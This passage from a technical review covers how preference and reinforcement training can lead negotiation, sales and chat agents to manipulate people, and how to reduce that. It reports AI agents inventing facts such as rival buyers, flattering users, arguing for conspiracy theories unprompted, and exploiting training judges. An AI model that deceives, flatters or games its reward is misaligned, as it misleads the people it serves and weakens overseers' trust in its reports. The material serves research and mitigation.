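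Populist rhetoric increased with both audiences, by 9.8% and 19.3% on average. These figures are more reliable because the untrained models already used such rhetoric in more than a fifth of their statements. This is the most consistent result, but it is also the least clear evidence of manipulation, because populist rhetoric isn't necessarily deceptive. With text feedback, disinformation on social media nearly tripled for Qwen but fell by 28.9% for Llama.

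El and Zou also tested one of the sales models on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The gain in appeal therefore also appeared with people, but the test didn't show whether false claims caused it. In one example, the trained model says that a watch case is made of silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. A shopper may like that detail or not notice it.

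The study provides evidence that training for an audience's approval can increase misleading content even when the prompt asks for truthfulness. Whether it does depends on the model, the task and the audience, which makes the finding narrower than the title suggests. The study also used single messages, so the audience could not question a claim before making a choice.

### When honest arguments teach a habit

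Removing lies from the training data may not be enough to prevent manipulation. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arguments about harmless topics. They took the arguments from the Anthropic collection that Dalmiere and colleagues used, leaving out the 280 written to be deceptive. The training was supervised, with no reward for changing anyone's mind.

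A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and the model being tested replied without any instruction to persuade. A model judge then decided whether that first reply tried to persuade the user to believe the claim. The table gives the share of first replies that tried to persuade.

| Kind of claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
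| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

The large increase for conspiracy theories could come from a general habit of contradicting people rather than a tendency to favor false beliefs. Every simulated user started out doubtful, so contradicting them would raise the score, and in several published examples the fine-tuned model begins by disagreeing with the user. The same habit might lead the model to argue with someone who already believed a conspiracy theory, but the test didn't include such users.

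Chang and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on neutral text, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the persuasive content. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and one persuasion dataset, and that nobody checked the judge's decisions in this version of the test. The judge may have a low threshold for persuasion, as it found persuasion in 78% of the original model's replies on controversial issues.

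The test counted attempts to persuade, so it doesn't show whether the arguments would have convinced anyone. But an agent that argues for a conspiracy theory unprompted is a problem even if it argues badly. Developers who train a sales or campaign agent should therefore check how it behaves on topics outside its training.

In these experiments, only fine-tuning consistently affected persuasion attempts. Changing the model's internal activations while it ran, to make it act evil, sycophantic or persuasive, had no consistent effect.

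### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest evidence from deployment is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended.

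OpenAI trains its models with online reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favor agreeable replies, so they probably also contributed to the sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release had much the same weakness as the new reward. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but users can also like a model because it flatters them. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' positive response, which it later called the wrong decision.

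The OpenAI case resembles what Williams and colleagues found in simulation, but it involved real users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has described its explanation as an early assessment. Sycophancy also isn't always manipulation. Praising a mediocre poem may do little harm, but encouraging an impulsive decision is closer to what the therapy agent did.

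Some companies also use DPO to make chatbots more engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta used online DPO, and later GRPO, to optimise one reply at a time. The main reward came from a model that predicted which reply would be more engaging to trained annotators. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement.

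In the exception, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat win rates above 65% as a warning sign. This safeguard can detect an agent whose replies score well but don't please users, but not one that keeps users engaged by manipulating them. The main response measures the researchers list include unnecessary refusals, preachy tone and positive sentiment, but not flattery or deception.

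### What carries over to multi-turn DPO

None of these studies trained an agent with multi-turn DPO, but the basic mechanism should still apply because it doesn't depend on who or what chose the winners.

The problem with filtering probably also applies here. After a judge removes the dialogues with obvious lies, trainers still rank the rest by score. The top-ranked dialogue may then be the one that misleads its listener as much as possible without the judge noticing.

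Targeting also seems likely to carry over. Preference pairs would favor flattery with gameable partners and honesty with others, and the policy could learn both because its replies depend on the conversation so far. However, the data would need to include enough gameable partners. If they accounted for 2% of a set of about a thousand pairs, like the one for SDPO, that might be only 20 pairs.

The number of training rounds is a bigger uncertainty. Williams and colleagues collected new conversations after every update, whereas SDPO trains once on a fixed set. In the example of the invented buyer, one round of imitation raised the rate of lying from 5% to only 9.5%. DPO could have a larger effect because it also makes the losing replies less likely, and most of those would be honest, but this needs to be tested directly.

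Manipulation can also develop over several turns, as when an agent spends two replies gaining someone's trust and then makes a false claim. SDPO gives equal weight to every reply in a winning segment, so it could teach the whole sequence, while training on single replies might reinforce only the false claim. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no more harm than with one or two, but their training was unstable at that length, so this result isn't very reassuring.

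Researchers also haven't tested whether persuasion spreads to new topics after DPO training. If the preferred responses are one-sided arguments and the rejected ones are balanced answers, DPO would discourage balance, which supervised training doesn't do. Persuasion might then spread further than in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. Researchers could find out fairly easily by training the same small model on such pairs and repeating the test, this time with some users who already believe the claims.

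## Reducing manipulation in data, reward and testing

Developers can reduce manipulation when they label the data, design the reward, choose the agent's training partners, and decide whether to release it. The labels are a good place to start because DPO reinforces everything in a winning dialogue, including any lies it contains.

### Relabelling a pair when the winner lies

The seller will accept as little as 200, and the buyer will pay up to 300. The buyer has just offered 230, and nobody else has made an offer. The table shows three ways the seller might respond.

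| Seller's next reply | Final price | Original label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone else has offered me 290." | 290 | Winner | Loser |
| "All right, 250." | 250 | Loser | Unused |
| "I'm asking 290. It's a year old and has no scratches." | 270 | Not yet generated | Winner |

Swapping the first two labels, the quickest correction, would teach the seller to give in as well as to be honest, because DPO raises the probability of the whole winning reply. The third reply asks for as much money as the dishonest one, so pairing those two leaves the false claim as the main difference. Trainers can produce such pairs in four steps.

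1. Compare each factual claim in the winning segment with a record of what was true, and find the first false one.
2. Replay the conversation several times from just before that claim, telling the agent to bargain firmly and say nothing false. Leave this instruction out of the training data, so that the agent learns to behave this way without it.
3. Make the best honest replay the winner and the dishonest segment the loser, with the same number of replies in each.
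4. If every honest replay ends without a deal, use one as the winner only if walking away was sensible. Otherwise, drop the pair.

The replay matters because the buyer agreed to 290 in response to the lie. If trainers only deleted the lie from the transcript, the buyer would seem to jump from 230 to 290 for no reason.

Trainers should also restart from the model saved before training on the wrong labels. Suppose that training has already moved the log-ratios to 1 for the lie and −1 for the honest reply. With $\beta = 0.1$, the corrected pair has a loss of $-\log\sigma(-0.2) = 0.80$. Its weight in the update is 0.55, only slightly more than the 0.50 for a new pair, so reversing the effect of the wrong labels could take about as much training as was done on them.

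The extra computation is modest. If a tenth of SDPO's 1,019 winners contained a lie, five replays of each would add about 500 conversations to the roughly 6,000 replays the method already requires. Keeping a record of the facts takes more work, especially for real conversations.

None of the multi-turn DPO studies described so far has tested this procedure. The closest evidence is mixed. Williams and colleagues found no clear advantage in using harmful conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them, but they didn't generate honest replacements. An agent that learns only what to avoid may switch to a trick the judge misses.

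### Crediting each reply on several dimensions

Trainers who use online reinforcement learning have no pairs to relabel, so they have to change the reward. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu and colleagues score each reply separately and on more than one dimension. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and rates how much each reply contributed to the result. The reward for reply $a_t$ in conversation $\tau$ is

$$
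z_{t,d} = \frac{G_d\,A_d(a_t,\tau)-m_d}{M_d-m_d}, \qquad
r_t = \frac{\gamma_1 z_{t,1}+\dots+\gamma_N z_{t,N}}{N}
$$

- $G_d$ is the whole conversation's score on dimension $d$, such as goal completion.
- $A_d(a_t,\tau)$ is the reply's contribution, from 0 to 1.
- $m_d$ and $M_d$ are the lowest and highest values of $G_d A_d$, so $z_{t,d}$ runs from 0 to 1. They presumably cover the whole dataset, because within one conversation $G_d$ would cancel and a failure could earn as much as a success.
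- $N$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma_d$ their weights. The main version gives equal weight to goal, relationship and knowledge.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then learns to predict $r_t$ from the conversation up to that reply. GRPO uses these predictions as the reward and trains the policy on one reply at a time. The whole procedure takes a little over 200 hours of computing on A100 chips.

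With GPT-4o as partner and judge, the trained agent scored 7.17 for goal completion on SOTOPIA's hard tasks and 8.31 on the full set, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o itself. Its score on the hard tasks was the highest in the comparison, but another training method, EPO, scored 8.41 on the full set.

The next table shows what each part of the reward contributed. The full method scores higher here because the partner is a cloned model. The last column is SOTOPIA's secrecy score, where 0 is the best possible.

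| Reward | Goal, hard | Goal, all | Secrets, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloned agent) | 6.76 | 7.80 | −0.09 |
| Goal, same for every reply | 5.61 | 6.76 | 0.00 |
| Goal, all credit to one reply | 6.64 | 7.72 | −0.07 |
| Goal, divided among the replies | 6.74 | 7.97 | −0.12 |
| Goal, each reply rated separately | 7.21 | 8.11 | −0.06 |
| Relationship, rated separately | 7.24 | 8.33 | −0.03 |
| Knowledge, rated separately | 6.93 | 7.76 | −0.03 |
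| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 8.57 | −0.61 |
| The same three plus believability | 6.30 | 7.11 | −0.08 |

Rewarding every reply with the whole conversation's score made the agent worse than using no reinforcement learning. Letting GPT-4o see how the conversation continued before it rated each reply helped. Without that context, the final agent scored only 6.69 on the hard tasks.

The benefit of combining dimensions is less certain than it appears in the table. Doubling the weight of any one of the three dimensions lowered the hard score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability lowered it to 6.30. According to the main text, the weights have little impact, but according to the appendix, changing them consistently hurts. The large advantage of equal weights looks partly like luck in one training run.

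### Three dimensions from one judge

Yu and colleagues argue that their agent isn't exploiting its reward, because it beat the cloned agent with five partners and five judges. The gain ranged from 0.86 to 1.49 points across the judges, so GPT-4o's scoring tendencies alone can't explain it. It varied much more across the partners, from 1.48 with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, the average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24.

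Human ratings are the clearest evidence on whether the added dimensions help. Four annotators rated 28 conversations per agent on the hard tasks, without knowing which agent was which.

| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with *SOTOPIA-π*'s method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewarded for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Rewarded on three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Adding the relationship and knowledge dimensions raised the average score from GPT-4o by 0.60 but the average from human raters by only 0.09. The samples are small, and GPT-4o's averages seem to come from a larger set of conversations, so the true difference between the two gains could be smaller. Still, the extra dimensions apparently added mostly qualities that GPT-4o scored higher than people did.

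This is to be expected when a single model scores every dimension, because averaging can't remove a bias that all three scores share, such as one toward friendly, detailed replies. The trained agent's replies were about twice as long as the cloned agent's (77 words against 37), and its conversations ran to 20 turns instead of 14. Yu and colleagues count this as evidence of richer conversation. Talking more also gives the agent more chances to reveal something, which may be why its secrecy score dropped.

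The reward can also credit lies directly. GPT-4o is instructed to consider how critical a reply was to the result, "not the quality of the utterance itself". If the seller closes a sale by inventing a rival buyer, and the sale scores 9 for the seller's goal, the lie can receive the full 9 before rescaling, while an accurate description of the item might receive 3. The researchers tested for toxic language and moral judgement and found the agent no worse than the cloned one, but neither test covers deception. They acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulative behavior.

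Checking replies against the recorded facts would probably reduce manipulation more than getting another rating from the same judge. The check should affect the conversation's score as well as the reply's. If trainers set only the lying reply's reward to zero, the reply that closes the deal at 290 is still rewarded for a price that the lie made possible.

### Programmed rules for a travel agent

Companies that deploy negotiators often need them to obey fixed rules. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that phones hotel managers for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, and asks them to lower room prices. Their method, REPO, is online reinforcement learning with three sources of reward.

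- A reward model, trained on 6,632 examples of preferred and rejected replies, supplies the main score.
- A model judge deducts points for specific faults. It takes off 5 for ignoring an upset manager, 20 for offering services outside the agent's role, and 30 for treating silence as agreement.
- Programmed checks search the text for patterns, such as mixed languages, repeated scripts and internal terms like "work-order".

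The programmed checks mostly catch formatting errors, because a program can find a banned word more easily than a promise the company can't keep. Preventing over-promising therefore depends mainly on the judge.

The judge and the checks scale the main score up or down:

$$
E = \operatorname{clip}(E_{\text{judge}}+E_{\text{checks}},\,-n,\,n), \qquad
R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{model}}\,(1+E/n) & \text{if } R_{\text{model}} \ge 0\\ R_{\text{model}}\,(1-E/n) & \text{if } R_{\text{model}} < 0\end{cases}
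$$

With $n = 100$, a deduction of 20 turns a score of 2 into 1.6 and a score of −2 into −2.4. This keeps training stable but weakens the rules. Suppose the reward model gives 2 to a clean reply and 3 to one with an improper promise. After the deduction, the reply with the promise still scores 2.4, which is higher than the clean reply. Even the largest deduction can only bring a positive score down to 0. For serious faults such as false claims, a fixed low reward that ignores the main score would be safer.

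Three experts rated the agents on 30 real conversations, and on 45 cases that an earlier model had handled badly.

| Training | Average rating (1 to 5) | Bad cases fixed | Fixed without a new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | – | – |
| DPO | 3.80 | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| GRPO | 4.30 | 71.1% | 44.4% |
| REPO | 4.63 | 93.3% | 75.6% |

In a live test on 9,653 conversations, managers agreed to 25.3% of the requested price changes, compared with 19.3% for Fliggy's older dialogue system. This is good evidence that the product improved, but not much evidence about the three-part reward, because the new system wasn't compared with a language model trained another way, and the researchers didn't report how often either system said something false.

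Their examples suggest that this was worth counting. The agent is told in its prompt that it knows only the target and current prices and must not make things up. Yet in one published reply, presented as an example of improved skill, it tells a manager that "several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered prices". This could be true, but the agent had no data on it.

The habit of making unsupported claims may come from the preference data. In one pair, the hotel has rejected an offer of 140 yuan, and both replies propose 152. The preferred reply also sympathises and says that nearby hotels are cutting their prices, while the rejected one only asks for 152. Unless the agent can look up local prices, trainers should write a third reply that sympathises without mentioning nearby hotels, and rank it above the other two.

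REPO's main advantage is that the company can correct a new fault quickly. It can edit the judge's instructions or add a pattern, then resume training without collecting new preference data. But this corrects only faults that someone has noticed, and a manager who believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it.

### Training a listener to resist false claims

A simulated partner will reward lies if it believes everything, but if it rejects every claim, it will also punish good arguments. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses DPO to train listeners that fall between these extremes, a method called persuasion-balanced training (PBT).

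Two small models discuss a trivia question after answering it separately. At each turn, the speaker produces several alternative replies. A persuader might appeal to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and a listener might resist or accept. The alternatives form a tree, which grows until the two agree or have taken four turns. Each reply $y$ gets a score

$$
s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y')
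$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that directly follow it. A reply with the right answer that leads to two more right answers scores 3. A wrong reply at the same point that leads to one right answer scores 1, so the two make a preference pair.

Unlike scoring each reply alone, this accounts for later turns. But because it adds up the scores instead of averaging them, and a branch ends at agreement, a reply that prolongs the argument has more chances to gain points than one that settles it correctly.

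Pairs that reward resistance are more common, so the researchers discarded some of them to balance the two kinds. They then trained each model on the preferred responses and applied DPO. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, including versions trained on only one kind of pair.

| Training pairs | Adopts misinformation | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
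|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1% → 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 65.2% → 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9% → 43.5% |
| Both (PBT) | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% |

Training only on resistance made the model too resistant to persuasion, and in some runs it refused to answer questions at all. The model trained with PBT resisted misinformation slightly less well but did better on everything else. The training dialogues came from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so training even a large listener doesn't require expensive data.

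PBT also helped when the large model worked with a smaller, untrained one. Before training, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the large model answered first, because the small one often persuaded it to abandon correct answers. PBT raised the average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and removed most of this gap. It also made the order matter less on commonsense questions, which the training hadn't covered.

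Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when a trained model would change its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict 96% of cases. The model switches when it finds the alternative more plausible. This works for trivia, where plausible answers are often correct, but it offers little protection against a seller who invents a rival buyer, because real sellers often have other offers, which makes the lie plausible.

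For negotiation, trainers could build similar trees in which the listener may ask for proof and scores a point when its final belief matches the recorded facts. A listener trained this way should be a better practice partner, since bluffing would work on it less often, and it would also be useful as a buyer's agent. These experiments tested neither use, and the researchers warn that resistance to persuasion could make a model harder to control.

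### Adding an opponent

A person who hears only one side may not know what the speaker has left out. One proposed remedy is debate, where two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a judge who has less information than they do. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes debaters trained with a multi-turn form of DPO, so its results are directly relevant to preference training for persuasion.

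The debaters argued over questions about short stories. They could read the stories, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human judgments, gave its confidence in each side at the end. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence over all the endings that followed it. Averaging makes the reward depend less on luck than it would if trainers tried each speech only once.

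Ordinary DPO ignores how much better the winner was. The researchers kept this information by setting a target probability for each pair:

$$
P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_0-r_1)\big), \qquad
\mathcal{L} = -P\log P_\theta - (1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)
$$

Here $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the rewards for the two speeches, $\gamma$ is 7 for debate, and $P_\theta = \sigma(\beta\log\rho(y_0)-\beta\log\rho(y_1))$ is the preference DPO calculates from the policy. If the judge's average confidence is 0.7 after one speech and 0.5 after the other, the target is 0.80. If the averages are 0.52 and 0.50, the target is only 0.53, so the pair has little influence. A small supervised term also raises the probability of the better speech.

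For comparison, they trained a lone persuader, which they call a consultant, to argue for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Training raised the debater's win rate from 31% to 67%, and the rate at which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to 50%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but showed no clear trend as the consultant improved.

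By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. A second judge, not used in training, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge did (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they had learned probably worked only on the training judge.

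Debate helped the judge mostly by showing it the evidence for both sides. Accuracy was 68% when the judge heard one consultant, 72% when it heard a separate consultant for each answer and the researchers combined its verdicts, 75% when it read both consultants together, and 77% for debate. Rebuttal seems to have added little, since debates with only one speech per side, which left no room for it, were as useful to the judge as longer ones. An opponent may also discourage empty claims during training, because such claims look weak beside a real quotation.

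Later evidence suggests that competition alone doesn't prevent manipulation. El and Zou's models also competed for an audience's votes, yet disinformation rose in their main experiment. That audience never saw the facts, whereas the judge in the debates could compare passages from the story. The British political experiments fit the pattern seen with the consultant. A single model argued with each person, and choosing the most persuasive replies made open models slightly less accurate.

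For a sales agent, the opponent could be a second model that has the same product facts and argues for a competing product or for waiting. The agent would earn its reward only if the simulated customer still chose to buy after hearing both. This roughly doubles the computation for each conversation, and it may not suit every product. Arnesen and colleagues caution that other researchers couldn't reproduce debate's advantage outside reading comprehension, so developers should try it on a small scale first.

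### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The European Union bans some manipulation regardless of what the developer intended to train. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act to apply.

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
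3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behavior. The Act specifies that this happens by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely. *Recital 29*, on the European Commission's website, says this harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time. It adds that legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, don't count as harmful manipulation in themselves.

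Under the recital, the ban can apply even if nobody meant to cause harm. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also call for chatbot providers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation. Given the experiments on training for user approval, a company that trains on customers' ratings would struggle to argue that manipulation was unforeseeable.

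Many of the lies described so far would probably fall outside Article 5. A seller's agent that gains €40 by inventing a rival buyer has deceived someone but hardly caused significant harm, though consumer law may still forbid the lie. A therapy agent that encourages a gambling habit is much closer to the ban, and so is a debt-collection agent that pressures people in severe poverty. The European Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly, partly because the fines for violating them are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

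The EU AI Act mostly exempts simulated training. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't cover research and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in the real world. The rules can therefore apply to a live trial with customers before the official launch.

The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* has since added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and left the wording on manipulation unchanged.

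### A checklist for release

The cheapest checks come first, and a failure at any step is a reason to go back before paying for the next one.

1. **Write down what the agent knows.** List the facts, prices and offers it may mention, and treat any other factual claim as unsupported.
2. **Search the winning dialogues.** Check their claims against that list, relabel the pairs that fail, and have a person read a random sample of those that pass.
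3. **Test the reward with planted lies.** Insert a false claim into some honest dialogues and score both versions. If the reward rises, change it before training.
4. **Test the practice partner.** Make sure that it sometimes refuses, and that it penalises a lie it can detect.
5. **Count false claims before and after training.** Use tasks in which lying would help, and limit both models to the same reply length. Report the count next to the success rate, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other.
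6. **Look for selective harm.** Run the same tasks with simulated users who are lonely, in debt or easily persuaded, and report the results for each group separately.
7. **Get judgments from outside the training loop.** Use unfamiliar judges and human raters, and ask people who talked to the agent whether they felt misled once they have seen the facts.
8. **Review the law for the intended users.** Consider who could suffer significant harm, and do this before any live trial.
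9. **Release to a small group first.** Decide in advance what would stop the trial, and follow up after customers have had time to discover a lie. Finding no lies in 300 randomly chosen conversations still leaves room for a rate of about 1%, or 100 people in every 10,000, so keep checking after the full launch.
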